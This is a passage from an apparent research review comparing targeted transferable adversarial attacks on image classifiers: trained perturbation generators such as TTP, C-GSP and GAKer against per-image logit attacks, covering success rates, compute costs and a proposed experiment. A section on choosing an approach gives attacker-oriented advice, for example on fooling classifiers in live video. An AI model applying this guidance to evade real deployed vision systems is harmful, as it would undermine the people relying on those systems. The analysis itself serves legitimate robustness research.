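Han and colleagues warn that their single-class and 1,000-class results on ImageNet can't be compared directly. The differences between them are also very inconsistent. In attacks from ResNet-152 to ResNet-101, training for a single class rather than 1,000 raised the success rate of MAN's scaling version by 28 percentage points but lowered the concatenating version's by 3. Results for one class are also a poor guide to results for 1,000 when success varies as much between targets as it did for TTP.

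Part of CGNC's gain from specialising in one class may come from masking during the extra training, so the gain is weaker evidence than it seems that sharing a generator across classes lowers success. Fang and colleagues specialise the shared generator by fixing the text description to one class and continuing to train. When they did only this, success rose little for some classes and fell for others. They attribute this to overfitting, partly because the perturbation sometimes concentrates in a few regions of the image. Masking random patches of the perturbation during the extra training raised success considerably.

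If competition between the eight classes had been the main problem, removing the other seven should have helped even without masking. Masking might also improve the shared generator, so a fair comparison would use it for both the shared and class-specific generators.

Fang and colleagues also present this extra training as a low-compute alternative to class-specific generators when there are only a few targets. This holds if a trained general attacker is already available. Someone who wants to target a single class and has no general attacker would first have to train one, which takes several times as long as training one TTP generator if Sun and colleagues' timings for C-GSP are a guide.

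Sun and colleagues varied the number of training classes for GAKer from 10 to 500 and tested every version on the same ten known classes and the same 500 unknown ones. Using the same targets avoids the main weakness of MAN's ImageNet comparison. But they wanted to choose a number of training classes that generalises well to unknown targets, and they discuss only the results on those targets. Training on more classes also took more computation, and no version was trained on a single class.

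There is little evidence that sharing a generator between eight or ten classes does much harm. C-GSP's decline with hundreds of classes may come from too little training per class. In Sun and colleagues' test, it trained for 22 minutes per class, while TTP trained for 13 hours per class.

### Trained generators against per-image attacks

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, the logit attack with four surrogates beat TTP at caps of both 16 and 8. With one surrogate, TTP led only at the cap of 16. For the test's ten targets and 1,000 source images, the logit attack needs 3 million gradient passes with one surrogate, while ten TTP generators need 20 million. An attacker with several surrogates and a few thousand source images therefore has little reason to train TTP.

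Zhao and colleagues suspect that TTP does worse at the smaller cap because its perturbations rely on recognisable patterns of the target class, which need larger perturbations to show. The result may also depend on which cap the generators were trained for. A generator trained for a cap of 8 can learn to use it well, while clipping the output of one trained for 16 would remove part of the pattern.

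C-GSP can outperform a per-image attack even under a small cap. Yang and colleagues reduced the cap to 8 and used Inception-v3, a poor surrogate for the logit attack. C-GSP reached 36.1% on VGG-16 and 16.3% on ResNet-152, while the logit attack reached 2.1% and 0.8%.

The success rate also affects the computation required, because an attacker usually cares about the number of images that work. A per-image attack with success rate $p$ needs $s/p$ gradient passes per success. The logit attack succeeded 75.9% of the time from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, which makes 395 passes per success. From Inception-v3, it averaged 3.2% in the eight-target test, or about 9,400 passes per success.

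Training one TTP generator takes as many passes as achieving about 5,100 successes without a generator on the better surrogate, or about 210 on the poorer one. A generator is therefore worth training for far fewer successes when the surrogate is poor. An attacker who can choose a better surrogate should do that first, since public ResNet-50 weights are free.

Comparisons between per-image attacks and general attackers are rarer. Sun and colleagues tested SU, a per-image attack that also optimizes a random crop of the attacked image to resemble the target class. They ran it for 300 steps with the logit loss on the same 200 classes as their generators. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SU averaged 41.7% on seven victims, 6 points above C-GSP but 12 below GAKer.

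Nearly all of GAKer's advantage over SU came from victims unlike the surrogate. SU and GAKer performed about equally on ResNet-152 (83.2% and 83.4%) and DenseNet-121 (81.2% and 82.0%), but GAKer did much better on Inception-v3 (34.3%, against 15.0% for SU) and the transformer DeiT (50.3%, against 21.8%). Training on many images seems to help most when the victim's architecture is very different from the surrogate's.

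Newer per-image attacks may have closed this gap. In the 2026 benchmark, Everywhere did better than TTP on all four transformers, but nobody seems to have compared it with GAKer or Dual-Flow on the same targets.

The benchmark can't fill this gap because its table of targeted generator attacks includes only TTP, M3D and AIM, which are all class-specific. Wang and colleagues also advise against comparing attacks from different categories, because success varies widely between categories and attackers can combine methods. This is reasonable for judging a new technique, but an attacker deciding whether to train a generator has to compare across categories.

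The benchmark's generator results may also come from different targets than its per-image results. Covering the contest's assigned targets would take hundreds of generators for each of the three methods, so Wang and colleagues probably trained generators for fewer target classes. If so, some of the differences between TTP and the per-image attacks could be due to easier or harder targets.

AIM also averaged 8 points lower than TTP on the benchmark's seven undefended victims, although its developers had reported much better results than TTP's. The ranking of class-specific attackers is evidently unsettled too.

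### Choosing an approach

A per-image attack is the best choice for a few thousand images or fewer, and for larger jobs with only a few images per target. It also suits an attacker who has several good surrogates, or who changes surrogates often, since each change would make the generators out of date.

A class-specific generator is useful for making a classifier assign tens of thousands of images to the same target class. It is also useful for fewer images when each one has to be ready within milliseconds, as in live video, because the attacker can train the generator in advance. This holds even if the total computation is higher than for a per-image attack.

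A general attacker makes sense when there are many images and many targets, or when the attacker learns the target too late to optimise. For example, it can produce varied attacked images for adversarial training, which Han and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. For a few classes known in advance, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either class-specific or general generators.

The main open question is how much success a generator with enough training loses by covering many classes. The following experiment could settle this.

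1. Choose 20 target classes at random, and use the same surrogate, source images, perturbation budget and victims throughout.
2. Train one generator design separately for each of the 20 classes, with 2 million gradient passes each.
3. Train the same design on 100 classes that include those 20, once with 2 million passes in total and once with 2 million per class.
4. Compare the success rates on the same 20 targets, class by class, and repeat the training with different random seeds.
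5. Run a strong per-image attack on the same images and targets, and report the computation for every method.

If the shared generator does worse only with the shorter training, the problem is too little training per class. If it still does worse with 2 million passes per class, the generator is probably too small or the classes interfere with one another. Repeating the test with a larger generator would help distinguish those two explanations.

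The longer run in step 3 takes 200 million passes, or about 1,300 hours on one graphics card at the speed Sun and colleagues measured for TTP. Eight cards could finish it in about a week. The experiment is feasible, since Naseer and colleagues trained 100 TTP generators, which takes about the same number of passes. Testing all 1,000 classes would take ten times as long, which may be why nobody has published that test.
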